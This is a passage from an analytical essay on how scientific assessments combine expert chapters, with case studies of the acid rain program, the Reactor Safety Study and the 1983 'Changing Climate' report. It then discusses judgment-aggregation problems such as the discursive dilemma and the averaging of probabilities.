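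In the study's defence, most of these faults, including the assumption about fish, are known because Barney's staff wrote them down. The staff also compared their results with other global studies, some of which used more closely linked models, and found general agreement about the main problems. This agreement gives some support to the overall warning, but none to the individual figures. Clawson considered the report "seriously flawed" but "not egregiously bad" as a first attempt at a task that was probably impossible.

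Barney reports that teams in more than thirty countries had formed or were forming to study their own national futures, and that many modelled their work partly on Global 2000. He ran an institute that promoted such studies, so he had an interest in presenting them favourably, but their existence suggests that governments wanted what Carter had asked for.

### The acid rain program

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980, after President Carter had recommended ten years of research on acid rain. *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism* (*Science*, 1987) describes the program's task as examining the causes and effects of acid rain and recommending ways to reduce the harm. To make recommendations, the program would have to describe the condition of lakes and forests and also compare the damage with the cost of preventing it.

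The program was far larger than the other two assessments. Its annual budget rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987, according to the National Academies. Seven task groups, led by senior scientists from five federal agencies, divided the research. The program's managers were supposed to combine the results in periodic assessments and had planned to issue the first in 1985.

By April 1987 the program still had not issued the document. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, investigated the delay. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987) found that managers had underestimated the time and staff needed to review and approve the document. This is an easy mistake in a research program, where the integrator has to wait for the slowest task group and then get all the agencies to agree on what the combined results mean.

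GAO thought centralized management had strengthened the research. But it also found that changes in management had contributed to poor communication between the task groups, and that the program had reduced its work on economic effects. That reduction made it harder to answer Congress's question, because the program was less able to weigh the damage from acid rain against the cost of controls.

The interim assessment finally appeared in September 1987, in three volumes distilling about a thousand scientific papers and a fourth containing an executive summary. *Science* reported that the summary left the impression that there was "not much to worry about". The summary described the effects on crops and forests as negligible or absent, said that only a few lakes had become acidic, and predicted no significant further acidification in the northeast. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Report on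 Acid Rain Hotly Disputed* noted that this strongly supported the Reagan administration's view that acid rain did not justify expensive new controls.

Before the summary was released, environmental groups attacked it as a distortion of the research, although they did not criticize the three volumes it summarized. One of them, the Natural Resources Defense Council, called the summary "political propaganda". Canada's environment minister, Tom McMillan, said the conclusions were out of step with current research, according to the *Journal of Forestry*'s *NAPAP releases interim assessment* (1987). Canada also published a point-by-point rebuttal, complaining that the assessment left out relevant information.

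The critics accepted the three volumes, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the summary was detached from them. The critics also had a policy preference, since they wanted the pollution controls that the administration hoped to avoid. An accurate count of acidic lakes could also mislead, depending on the acidity threshold used. To settle the matter, a reader would have to trace each disputed sentence back to the volumes and check what the summary had omitted.

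Even if every statement about lakes and forests was accurate, together they did not establish whether controls were justified. That depended on the cost of the controls as well as the severity of the damage. Many readers concluded from the summary that controls were not worth their cost, but that conclusion needed the kind of economic analysis that the program had been cutting back.

The interim assessment came about halfway through the research, so the program still had a chance to give a fuller answer. Laurence Kulp, the program's former scientific director, wrote in *Acid Rain* that the final assessment would appear in 1990, with a set of reports on the state of the science. But Congress also amended the Clean Air Act that year, requiring power plants to cut the emissions responsible for acid rain. Even on Kulp's schedule, the final assessment would have had at most a few months to influence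 the law. A ten-year plan suits scientists who need long series of measurements, but Congress had not committed to waiting for the results before it acted.

The research remained useful after the law passed. NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress* explains that Congress asked the program to report periodically on how the new controls were working, on recent research, and on how much further acid deposition would have to fall to prevent ecological harm. These questions suited the program better than its original one because it had spent a decade learning to measure acid rain and its effects, and Congress had already decided that controls were worth having.

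## When has the summary departed from the chapters?

The 1987 acid rain summary drew complaints that it misrepresented the research behind it, as an earlier summary had. In 1978 a review panel compared a government study of nuclear reactor accidents with its summary and found that the summary described the study badly. Two groups of authors have compared a 1983 report on carbon dioxide and climate with its summary and reached opposite conclusions.

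### The Reactor Safety Study

In August 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it had begun a study of reactor accidents. According to the policy statement that Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress as chairman of the successor agency, the study was meant to provide a basis for recommendations on extending or changing the Price-Anderson Act. That law limits how much nuclear operators have to pay after an accident. To set such a limit, a government needs to know how likely a very costly accident is and how much harm it could do.

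The Atomic Energy Commission circulated a draft of WASH-1400 in April 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over as regulator in January 1975 and published the final study that October. Many people call it the Rasmussen report, after Norman Rasmussen of MIT, who directed it.

Serious reactor accidents were too rare for the study's staff to estimate their probability by counting them, so they worked from the failure rates of individual parts. They drew event trees, which start from a mishap such as a burst pipe and branch at each safety system, depending on whether it works. They also drew fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that sequence of events. The staff then used a separate model to estimate the harm to people outside the plant.

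The multiplication is accurate only if the analyst is right about which failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a maintenance error, they fail together about once in 900 attempts. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and an analyst who overlooked it here would underestimate the chance of losing both pumps by a factor of about eleven.

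The Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced the final study in a press release full of reassuring comparisons. It put the chance that a person living near a plant would be fatally injured in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

For a million people living near reactors, an annual risk of one in five billion each means an average of one death every 5,000 years. The same average could come from an accident that killed a thousand people once in five million years. Someone deciding how to insure against disasters needs to know which kind of risk it is, and can't learn that from the average.

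The press release also claimed that after an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor per year, later illnesses other than thyroid nodules would be hard to detect because they would be such a small percentage of the normal rate. But an effect that is hard to detect can still be large. In a region where 20,000 people die of cancer every year, a 1 per cent increase means 200 more deaths, which ordinary variation could hide.

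Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee responsible for the subject, wrote to the regulator with misgivings about the study, particularly its Executive Summary. In July 1977 the regulator set up a Risk Assessment Review Group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California at Santa Barbara. The group was clearly not a panel of opponents of nuclear power. Its seven members included Frank von Hippel of Princeton and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research organisation. Another member, Robert Budnitz, had joined the regulator's own research office by the time the group reported.

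In September 1978 the group concluded that the Executive Summary was "a poor description of the contents of the report" and had lent itself to misuse. The summary did not adequately convey how bad an accident could be or how uncertain the probabilities were, so readers could form a more favourable view of reactors than the study justified. Yet the group credited the study itself with showing why consequences other than early deaths matter, so better material was available than appeared in the summary.

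Harold Lewis was blunter when he presented the findings to the commissioners. He told them that the Executive Summary was not a summary. He thought it was written to tell the public that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should never have been attached to the study.

If he was right, the summary addressed a different question from the one the study was meant to answer. Congress needed to know the size and likelihood of rare disasters for the Price-Anderson Act. A comparison with other dangers may help citizens judge whether to worry more about reactors than about, say, aircraft, but Congress could not use it to set a liability limit.

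The regulator's claims in 1975 look quite different next to the Review Group's findings:

| The regulator's claim in 1975 | The Review Group's finding in 1978 |
|---|---|
| The risk is very low compared with other natural and man-made risks | The Executive Summary makes this comparison look more favourable than the study warrants |
| The study gives an "objective and meaningful estimate" of public risk | The study greatly understates the error bounds on its accident probabilities |
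| The staff carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments | The staff left some cogent comments unacknowledged and evaded others |

Only the first row is about the summary. The others describe faults in the study and in how its staff handled criticism. According to the Review Group, the error bounds were too narrow, in part because data were often inadequate, the staff could not quantify common cause failures, and some of their statistical methods were questionable. The group could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low.

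These faults need different remedies. A faithful summary would still have given readers too much confidence, because it would have repeated the body's error bounds, which were too narrow. Widening those bounds would have done little for people who read only the summary if the summary still played down the uncertainty. An editor could have caught the summary's faults by comparing it with the body, but probably only someone who understood reactors would have noticed the missing common causes.

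The Review Group also found the study so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning, which "crippled many efforts" at responsible peer review. If specialists had this much trouble, a member of Congress with only the summary had little chance of noticing that it departed from the study.

In December 1978 Harold Denton, director of the regulator's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, reported on how its staff had used WASH-1400. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the staff (not Harold Lewis), sent Denton's report to a licensing appeal board the following March. Denton's staff had found many mentions of the study but only a few licensing matters in which it played a substantive part. They singled out three for reconsideration. In one, the staff had used the study's overall probability of a core melt as a benchmark when proposing a safety target.

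The survey also found that most of the staff's correspondence on the subject did not properly qualify the study's uncertainties, and Denton acknowledged that staff might have used the results to calm concerns improperly. Some critics argued that reliance on WASH-1400 had contributed to faulty decisions and misleading statements to Congress. Denton's staff were reviewing their own conduct, so their finding that the study had rarely affected licences deserves some caution. Their admission about the correspondence is more convincing because it was against their interest.

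On 18 January 1979, more than three years after the study was published, the commissioners accepted the Review Group's findings. They withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and said they no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. In future, anyone who received the study or its summary would also receive the Review Group's report and the new policy statement.

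The commissioners kept the method, however, and supported its wider use. Staff could use it to rank accident sequences or compare designs, but not to state absolute probabilities without adequate data. This distinction is reasonable because if every estimate is ten times too low, the ranking is still correct but the total is also ten times too low. The Review Group itself had called WASH-1400 a substantial advance and the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities then available.

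### *Changing Climate* and its synthesis

The dispute over the National Academy of Sciences' *Changing Climate* (1983) is harder to settle. The report originated in the Energy Security Act of 1980, through which Congress and President Carter tried to replace imported oil with synthetic fuels made from coal and shale. Some scientists warned that these fuels would release more carbon dioxide than ordinary ones. The act therefore required a study of how fossil fuels, including synthetic ones, would affect atmospheric carbon dioxide, and what economic, physical, climatic and social effects would follow.

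The academy gave the work to a Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee under William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Its members included physical scientists, such as the oceanographer Roger Revelle, and two economists, William Nordhaus and Thomas Schelling. The nearly 500-page report contained eight separately authored reports and a ninety-page synthesis. The committee also issued an executive summary in 21 numbered paragraphs, which the *New York Times* printed almost word for word the day after publication.

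The committee expressed deep concern about future warming. It recommended a larger research program, including work on alternative fuels, but no near-term change in energy policy. In his preface, Nierenberg called for "concern, but not panic".

Twenty-five years later, Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of altering the summary and conclusions to play down the physical scientists' concerns. They argued in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008) that scientists had been moving towards a consensus for limiting carbon dioxide. They claimed that Nierenberg had relied on the economists' arguments to resist it because he believed that people would adapt easily.

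*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) responds to the accusations using the committee's minutes, letters and drafts. Nicolas Nierenberg is the chairman's son, so he had a personal stake in the outcome. But the paper quotes the records at length, and some of the accusations don't match them.

Oreskes and colleagues had suggested, for instance, that Nierenberg's place on President Reagan's transition team helped to explain his appointment, but the academy's Climate Research Board had chosen him to lead its work on carbon dioxide a year before Reagan's election. They also found it striking that the committee included economists, although Congress had asked for an assessment of economic effects. And they cited a meeting at which Nierenberg supposedly promoted a theory suggesting that warming was not a serious concern, but the minutes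 record that he called the theory speculative and said most oceanographers disagreed with it.

Jesse Ausubel wrote most of the synthesis, with some guidance and editing from Nierenberg. This also weakens the case against the chairman, but it doesn't rule out the economists' influence on the synthesis. Ausubel had been helping Nordhaus with his model of future emissions, and in March 1982 he reported to the committee on Schelling's chapter, so he knew the economists' work especially well. His familiarity with it is a more plausible route for an economic perspective to enter the synthesis than pressure from the chairman, though it isn't evidence of bias.

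### Did the members agree with it?

The committee met for two days in March 1983 to go over the synthesis, then sent the report to the members of its parent board and sixteen outside experts. Most reviewers who commented on the synthesis thought it clear and balanced. Ausubel distributed the reviews in July and asked committee members to suggest changes. Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the exact draft the reviewers saw or any record of the committee's replies, so nobody knows how much difference the reviews made.

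Nierenberg wrote in the preface that all members could "wholeheartedly and responsibly endorse" the general findings in the synthesis and that no major dissents had emerged. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, supported this account in a 2007 email to Oreskes, writing that he would never have let the report go forward if a member had explicitly objected. Perry had helped produce the report, so he was not a neutral witness, but the surviving minutes don't contradict him.

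Revelle, the ecologist George Woodwell, the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky and Nierenberg had also served together on an earlier, smaller panel under Schelling. In 1980 that panel concluded that carbon dioxide would pose very difficult policy questions, but "we can learn faster than the problem can develop". Some of the physical scientists had therefore accepted a wait-and-learn position three years before *Changing Climate* appeared, which is strong evidence that Nierenberg did not impose it on them.

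Agreement among the members doesn't show that the synthesis followed from the chapters. Nierenberg wrote in the same preface that the members felt incapable, as a group, of judging the details of each paper's analysis. They could judge whether the general conclusions sounded right, but a member who can't assess the chapter on ice sheets can't easily tell whether the synthesis represents it properly, or whether a different result in that chapter should have changed the conclusions.

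The timing also raises doubt about whether any finding in the chapters would have changed the report's tone. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, the committee had settled the tone by the spring of 1982, although the chapter drafts were not complete until the following spring. The committee did have some findings by then, from Revelle's two workshops on sea level and water supplies, and it could have changed the tone later.

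### The synthesis beside the chapters

The only way to settle the main charge is to compare the texts. Oreskes and colleagues claimed that the synthesis took the most optimistic view wherever there was uncertainty. The passages that Nierenberg and colleagues quote or describe in reply can be set out side by side:

| Subject | The chapters | The synthesis or executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | In the average case, the level reaches 600 parts per million, a nominal doubling, around 2070 | Takes its projections from this chapter |
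| Warming from a doubling | Up to about 4.5°C if the preindustrial level was near 300 parts per million; below about 3°C if it was well below 300 and nothing else intervened | The lower end of the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C is more probable |
| Sea level | A probable rise of about 70 cm in 100 years, with a much faster rise "not unlikely" over the following several centuries | About 70 cm in 100 years, continuing afterwards, with a page on the West Antarctic ice |

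The carbon dioxide projection was lower than many earlier ones because Nordhaus changed the method. Earlier forecasters had often assumed that fossil fuel use would keep growing at a fixed rate. At the commonly used 4.3 per cent a year, emissions double about every sixteen years and the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles by 2035. Nordhaus instead gave low, medium and high values to variables such as population and economic growth, then ran his model with different combinations of these values. The committee had asked Nordhaus, an economist, for the forecast used in the synthesis, and Ausubel did not omit a rival forecast, because no other chapter contained one.

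Oreskes and colleagues accused Nierenberg of inserting the sentence about warming without evidence. The evidence is in a chapter by a panel under Gunter Weller, which reasoned from the temperature record. By the early 1980s, carbon dioxide had reached around 340 parts per million. That was a rise of about 13 per cent if it had started at 300, or about 28 per cent if it had started at 265, which another contributor, Leonard Machta, thought possible. If a larger rise produced the same observed warming, the climate must be less sensitive. In this example, the lower starting level implies roughly half the sensitivity.

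The accusation is therefore wrong, but the summary was firmer than the chapter. Weller's panel added the condition that no other influence on the climate had intervened. The executive summary, as Nierenberg and colleagues paraphrase it, omits this condition. The panel also described the past century's temperature fluctuations as "inadequately explained", so another influence was quite possible. Something that cooled the earth could have masked part of the warming from carbon dioxide.

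Revelle's chapter on sea level offers the chairman's critics less support. It estimated a rise of 70 cm, well below earlier estimates of 144 to 217 cm. Specialists at his workshop had judged it highly unlikely that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disappear in less than 200 years. The committee acknowledged the danger, devoting a page of the synthesis to the ice sheet, compared with about three pages in Revelle's chapter. It also warned that even a 70 cm rise could cause erosion, storm surges and salty groundwater.

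But Nierenberg and colleagues note that Oreskes and colleagues wrote of the synthesis but were citing the executive summary. A page in the synthesis doesn't answer a complaint about the executive summary, because a ninety-page synthesis can be faithful to the chapters and still have a misleading summary. Most newspaper readers saw only the executive summary, so a full comparison has to check it as well as the synthesis and the chapters.

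Nierenberg and colleagues also point out that the first thirteen paragraphs of the executive summary deal entirely with science. This is only weak evidence about whether the report took the economists' view, because a summary could describe the physics accurately for thirteen paragraphs and then judge its importance by one discipline's standards in the remaining eight.

They also argue, more strangely, that the chapters could hardly have agreed or conflicted, because each covered its own topic and drew no general conclusions. But the food and fisheries projections in Global 2000 also covered different topics, and they conflicted badly. If no chapter drew general conclusions, the overall verdict on how serious the problem was must have come from somewhere else.

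Schelling's chapter is the most likely source. The committee left the whole question of social impacts to him as a "committee of one", and his chapter largely repeated the conclusions of the panel he had led in 1980. He emphasized that the world fifty or a hundred years later might have very different problems. Nobody else was assigned to judge how much the physical changes would matter to people, so the committee depended heavily on his judgement, even if nobody intended to favour economics.

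Oreskes and colleagues argued that Schelling's framing was too relaxed because the physical scientists expected changes within the lifetimes of current decision-makers. Nierenberg and colleagues found no citation for this claim. Most people making decisions in 1983 would not live to see the projected doubling in 2070. But some changes would come sooner, so we can't tell from the doubling forecast when the effects would become important.

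The economists also did not all take the same view. In their emissions chapter, published by the National Academy of Sciences, Nordhaus and Gary Yohe warned against basing policy on best guesses and wanted policymakers to consider the full range of outcomes and the likelihood of each. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that warming costs $10 billion and a 5 per cent chance that it costs $1,000 billion. The unlikely outcome contributes $50 billion to the expected loss and the likely one only $9.5 billion. By this reasoning, the committee could not justify setting aside the worst scenarios just because it considered them improbable in the near term. Following the economists more closely here might have produced a more worried synthesis.

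### Would different findings have changed the advice?

The Environmental Protection Agency published its own report, *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, two days before *Changing Climate*. Its forecasts were much worse, with more than 5°C of warming by 2100 and a sea level rise of 48 to 380 cm. Yet it reached essentially the same policy conclusion, that no realistic option would significantly delay the warming. It found that a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would help, but judged this economically and politically infeasible.

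Nierenberg and colleagues use this to show that *Changing Climate* was in the mainstream. It also suggests that the committee's advice did not depend much on its climate chapters. The two groups started with very different forecasts, but neither recommended immediate changes to energy policy. Both believed that no practical alternative to fossil fuels was ready.

That belief may have been correct in 1983. But the committee had agreed in March 1982 to look at policy options without costing them, on the grounds that talk of mitigation was premature. Nordhaus's model could estimate how high a carbon tax would have to be to change people's choice of fuel. Without an estimate of what the tax would cost the economy, the committee had little basis for weighing it against the damage it might prevent.

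On the evidence so far, Nierenberg did not override his colleagues, and the synthesis reported most of the physical findings fairly. Its policy advice is less clearly based on the chapters. Nierenberg and colleagues also defend the report by noting that its projections came much closer to the scientific consensus of 2007 than the Environmental Protection Agency's did. The chapter authors deserve credit for that, but it can't show whether the committee had good grounds for its advice in 1983.

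### How a summary comes loose

The two cases suggest several ways a summary can depart from its chapters even when its author invents nothing. The simplest is to omit uncertainty. In the dam example, suppose the engineer's £4 million for repairs was the middle of a range from £1 million to £8 million. The town should remove the dam if repairs cost £4 million, but keep it if they cost £1 million. A chair who printed only the middle figure would quote the engineer correctly but hide that her evidence didn't settle whether to keep the dam. Readers can detect this by checking whether the summary includes the range and conditions that the chapter gave for each important number.

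When a summary answers a different question from the one the sponsor asked, the fault is harder to catch by checking numbers. The chair might write that the dam is less dangerous than the town's road bridge, with a sound engineering source for both risks, but the council still wouldn't know whether to keep the dam. Harold Lewis saw this fault in the reactor summary, where a comparison with other dangers had replaced an account of the study. To notice it, a reviewer has to compare the summary with the sponsor's original question as well as with the chapters.

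An integrator can also adopt one discipline's framing for the whole report. Every discipline has habits about which harms to count, how far ahead to look and how much proof to demand before acting. An integrator can summarize every chapter accurately and still follow one discipline's habits when turning the findings into advice. Tracing sentences to their sources won't reveal this, because the framing affects how the integrator interprets the findings.

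One test of a summary is whether an expert from another field who accepted all the same findings would reach the same overall view. Two reviewers of *Changing Climate* reached different ones. One complained that the committee had missed a chance to calm people, since its own chapters made dramatic harm look unlikely for a long time. The other, Alvin Weinberg, who had built his career around nuclear power, thought the draft amounted to "let's cool it" and wanted a prominent paragraph on the need for reactors. Weinberg had an obvious interest in the answer, but the disagreement shows that the chapters alone did not determine the report's tone. Whoever wrote the synthesis had to make a further judgement, which readers could have assessed more easily if the committee had stated it separately and given its reasons.

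## Why can sound chapters fail to give a sound conclusion?

The failures described so far came from missing editors, clashing models and slanted summaries. But an integrator who reports every chapter fairly can still reach a bad answer, because how she combines them can introduce an error that no chapter contains. Philosophers and economists have identified several ways this can happen, and most take only a few lines of arithmetic to check.

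### Majorities that contradict each other

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Philosophers now call it the discursive dilemma, and it affects any group that votes on connected questions. List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, illustrates it with an expert committee reporting on air pollution in a city. The committee judges two premises. The first is that particle pollution averages more than 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and the second is that, if it does, residents have a significantly higher risk of respiratory disease. The conclusion is that residents do have this higher risk. In the example, an expert who rejects either premise also rejects the conclusion.

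| | Pollution is above 50 | If so, the risk is higher | The risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each expert's own views are consistent. Two of the three experts accept each premise, but only Expert 1 accepts both. If the committee writes a chapter on pollution levels, a chapter on health and a summary, and each accurately states what most of the experts think, the report will contradict itself.

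Each premise of an argument can have majority support in a group even when every member rejects the conclusion. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss. Each doubts a different premise, so every premise has two supporters, but all three vote against the sacrifice. An integrator who looked only at the majority view on each premise would recommend a sacrifice that nobody supported.

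### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this defect. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgements can meet all of the following conditions, if the group has to judge at least two separate premises and also whether both are true:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual judgements, provided that each person's judgements are complete and consistent.
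- **Anonymity.** Everyone's judgements count equally.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a statement depends only on what the members think of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- **Collective rationality.** The group takes a position on every statement, accepts whatever follows from its positions, and never accepts a statement together with its denial.

To prove this for three people, suppose Ann accepts both premises, Ben accepts only the first, and Cara accepts only the second. Each premise has two supporters, and so does the statement "the premises are not both true", which Ben and Cara accept. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat statements with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. It contradicts itself if it accepts them all. It also does so if it rejects them all, because rejecting the third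 statement commits it to saying that both premises are true.

A group therefore has to give something up. It can let a chair decide, which violates anonymity, or rely on its members to agree closely enough that the problem doesn't arise, which gives up universal domain. It can also leave some statements undecided. With three statements to judge, a group stays consistent if it accepts only those that more than two-thirds of its members support. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that member is consistent. On a committee of three, however, "more than two-thirds" means unanimity. List points out that people who ask an expert committee for advice usually expect it to take a definite position.

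### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The remaining option is to give up systematicity by treating premises and conclusions differently. A group can vote on the premises and work out the conclusion from the results, or vote only on the conclusion. The pollution committee would announce a higher risk under the first procedure and deny it under the second.

Voting on the premises also requires someone to decide which statements are the premises. List uses the pollution example to show that this choice can change the committee's conclusions. If the committee votes on the pollution level and the disease risk, it must conclude that pollution above 50 does not raise the risk. If it votes on the disease risk and on whether pollution above 50 raises that risk, it must conclude that pollution is not above 50. Whoever drafts an assessment's outline can therefore influence its answer without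 changing any expert's opinion.

If the question has a correct answer, it is possible to compare how often each procedure finds it. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, do this for a university department that should give a candidate tenure only if she is good at both teaching and research. Suppose there are three voters, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of judging her teaching correctly and the same chance for her research. Their formulas give these chances of a correct decision:

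| The candidate is good at | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 42% | 30% |
| One of the two | 77% | 85% |
| Neither | 88% | 93% |

Voting on the conclusion is better at turning down weak candidates, partly because a voter's mistakes can cancel out. A voter who wrongly thinks a poor teacher is good, and a good researcher poor, still correctly votes no. If only decisions reached without such mistakes count, voting on the premises succeeds 42 per cent of the time and voting on the conclusion 30 per cent, whatever the candidate is like. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the premises is always better by this stricter measure, and usually better overall. Voting on the conclusion can do better overall when the group is small, its members are not very competent, or few candidates meet the standard.

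The stricter standard, which requires the right conclusion for the right reasons, suits an assessment. A town that gets the right advice about its dam for the wrong reasons won't know whether to change its plans when the price of repairs falls.

### Giving each premise to specialists

Both procedures require everyone to judge everything, which makes little sense when the premises belong to different sciences. For such cases, List describes a "distributed premise-based procedure", in which each subgroup votes only on the premise it knows best and the conclusion follows from their verdicts. An assessment does something similar when it assigns chapters to separate teams and derives its answer from their findings.

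The drawback of specialising is that fewer people judge each premise. A larger group's majority is more reliable when its members make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. List calculates how much more accurate specialists must be to make up for their smaller numbers. Suppose 50 people are each right 60 per cent of the time about either of two premises. If they split into two teams of 25, they do better than the whole group did as long as specialising raises their accuracy above 64 per cent. But if 52 people who are already right 75 per cent of the time split into four teams, their accuracy must rise above 91 per cent. The two teams need only the small improvement that List says is typically enough, while members of the four teams would have to eliminate nearly two-thirds of their errors.

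Even good specialists can produce a doubtful conclusion if it depends on many premises. Suppose a conclusion needs five premises, each judged in a separate chapter, and each chapter has an independent 0.9 chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. To raise that to 0.9, each chapter would need about a 0.98 chance of being right.

More authors can help. If three authors judge each premise independently, each with a 0.9 chance of being right, their majority is right with probability 0.97, and all five majorities are right with probability 0.87. But authors in the same field read the same papers and may share the same mistakes. If the three authors of a chapter are always right or wrong together, the probability that all five majorities are right stays at 0.59.

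Specialists' verdicts can also add up to a conclusion that everyone rejects. *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation* shows that, under plausible conditions, giving two or more subgroups the final say on their own subjects can conflict with the principle that a group should accept whatever all its members accept. Suppose the town should keep the dam if and only if a repair is affordable and the state will renew the licence. The engineer thinks the repair is affordable but expects the state to refuse the licence. The lawyer expects the state to renew it but doubts that the town can afford the repair. Both would remove the dam, yet their verdicts on their own subjects imply that the town should keep it.

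The specialist verdicts look more trustworthy here because each expert's objection concerns the other's field. They would look less trustworthy if the lawyer had seen an inspection report that the engineer had not, and the procedure gives the lawyer no way to mention it. The procedure also cannot supply a missing premise, such as the cost of the fish pass, which nobody thought to price.

### Averages and products

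Many experts would rather give a probability than a yes or no. This avoids some artificial certainty but creates a new problem for the integrator. Suppose the engineer and the lawyer each estimate the chance that the repair is affordable and the chance that, if it is, the state renews the licence.

| | Repair is affordable | Licence is renewed, if so | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
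| Lawyer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 or 0.25 |

Each expert multiplies the two estimates and gets 0.09, so their answers also average 0.09. An integrator who averages the estimates within each chapter and then multiplies gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Her arithmetic is correct, but her estimate is almost three times as high as either expert's.

The two answers differ because multiplying the averages ignores a connection between the repair and the licence. Suppose the town thinks that one expert is right about both subjects but has no idea which. If the repair turns out to be affordable, that is evidence for the engineer, whose chance of being right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But the engineer is pessimistic about the licence, so the chance of getting the licence falls from 0.5 to 0.18. The chance of both an affordable repair and a licence is then 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.09.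 Multiplying the averages would be reasonable if being right about repairs were no evidence of being right about licences.

If the town trusts each expert only on his or her own subject, as in List's distributed procedure, it gets a third answer, 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The same four estimates thus support answers from 0.09 to 0.81, and an integrator can't choose among them without knowing why the experts disagree.

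Pivato (2008) explains in *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation* that averaging experts' opinions generally fails to preserve independence. Even if every expert believes that two events are unrelated, their averaged opinion can make one event evidence about the other. The only weighted average that always avoids this problem gives all the weight to one person.

A similar difficulty affects quantities such as costs and interest rates. *Collective economic decisions and the discursive dilemma* (Claussen and Røisland, 2005), a working paper from Norway's central bank, proves that averaging estimates of the premises always gives the same result as averaging the conclusions only if the formula linking premises to conclusion is linear. Addition and subtraction are linear, but multiplying two uncertain quantities is not. The dam calculation only subtracts costs from the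 value of the reservoir, so the integrator gets the same result by averaging the experts' figures for each item as by averaging their final totals.

Medians are riskier than averages because they can go wrong even in simple addition. Adapting an example from Claussen and Røisland, suppose three experts put the cost of the repair at £2 million, £4 million and £1 million, and the cost of the fish pass at £3 million, £1 million and £2 million. The median for each item is £2 million, which makes £4 million in total. But the experts' own totals are £5 million, £5 million and £3 million, with a median of £5 million. If every chapter reports its median as the best estimate, an integrator who adds them up can understate the bill. In a later paper, *A quantitative discursive dilemma* (2007), Claussen and Røisland extend the analysis to a broader class of rules and again find that the form of the formula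 determines whether a group can reach consistent estimates.

### Claims that depend on one another

Even with an agreed probability for each claim, an integrator may be unable to say how likely it is that all the claims are true. Suppose three chapters each make a claim with probability 0.66, about where the IPCC's term "likely" begins. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or 0.29, so a conclusion that depends on all three is unlikely.

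If the integrator doesn't know how the three claims are related, the probability that all of them are true could be anything from 0 to 0.66. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and each claim is false in 34 of them. If all three are false in the same 34 futures, they are all true in the other 66. But if the false cases overlap as little as possible, there are enough of them (3 × 34 = 102) to put at least one false claim in every future, so the three are never all true together.

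In real assessments, three chapters that use the same forecast of economic growth may all be right or all be wrong, depending on whether the forecast is right, which raises the joint probability towards 0.66. Claims can also compete, as the plans for oil in Global 2000 could, which lowers the joint probability.

To estimate the probability that all three claims are true, the integrator has to ask how likely the second is if the first is true, and how likely the third is if both are. In a large assessment, each of these questions spans two or more chapters, so no single chapter team is well placed to answer it. Asking the chapter authors for more precise probabilities for their separate claims won't fix this. If the first claim has a probability of 0.66 and the answers to the two questions are 0.8 and 0.9, the joint probability is 0.66 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.48, whether or not the claims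 are independent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind to estimate the risk from power-seeking AI.

### What discussion can change

The experts in these examples give their judgements without explaining them. Pivato shows how much information this can lose. Suppose a wreck is equally likely to be anywhere on a square map. One expert knows that it lies in the western half, and another knows that it lies in the southern half. Each gives a probability of 0.5 that it is in the south-west quarter, so any average is also 0.5. If they shared what they knew, they would both be certain that it is there.

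Experts don't always need to share all their data to combine their results. If they have measured the same quantity with equally accurate instruments, each can report just an average and the number of measurements. Suppose one expert gets an average of 10 from 90 measurements and another gets 20 from 10 measurements. The combined average is 11, but an integrator who saw only the two averages might say 15. This mistake is hard to avoid when a chapter gives its conclusion without the amount of evidence behind it.

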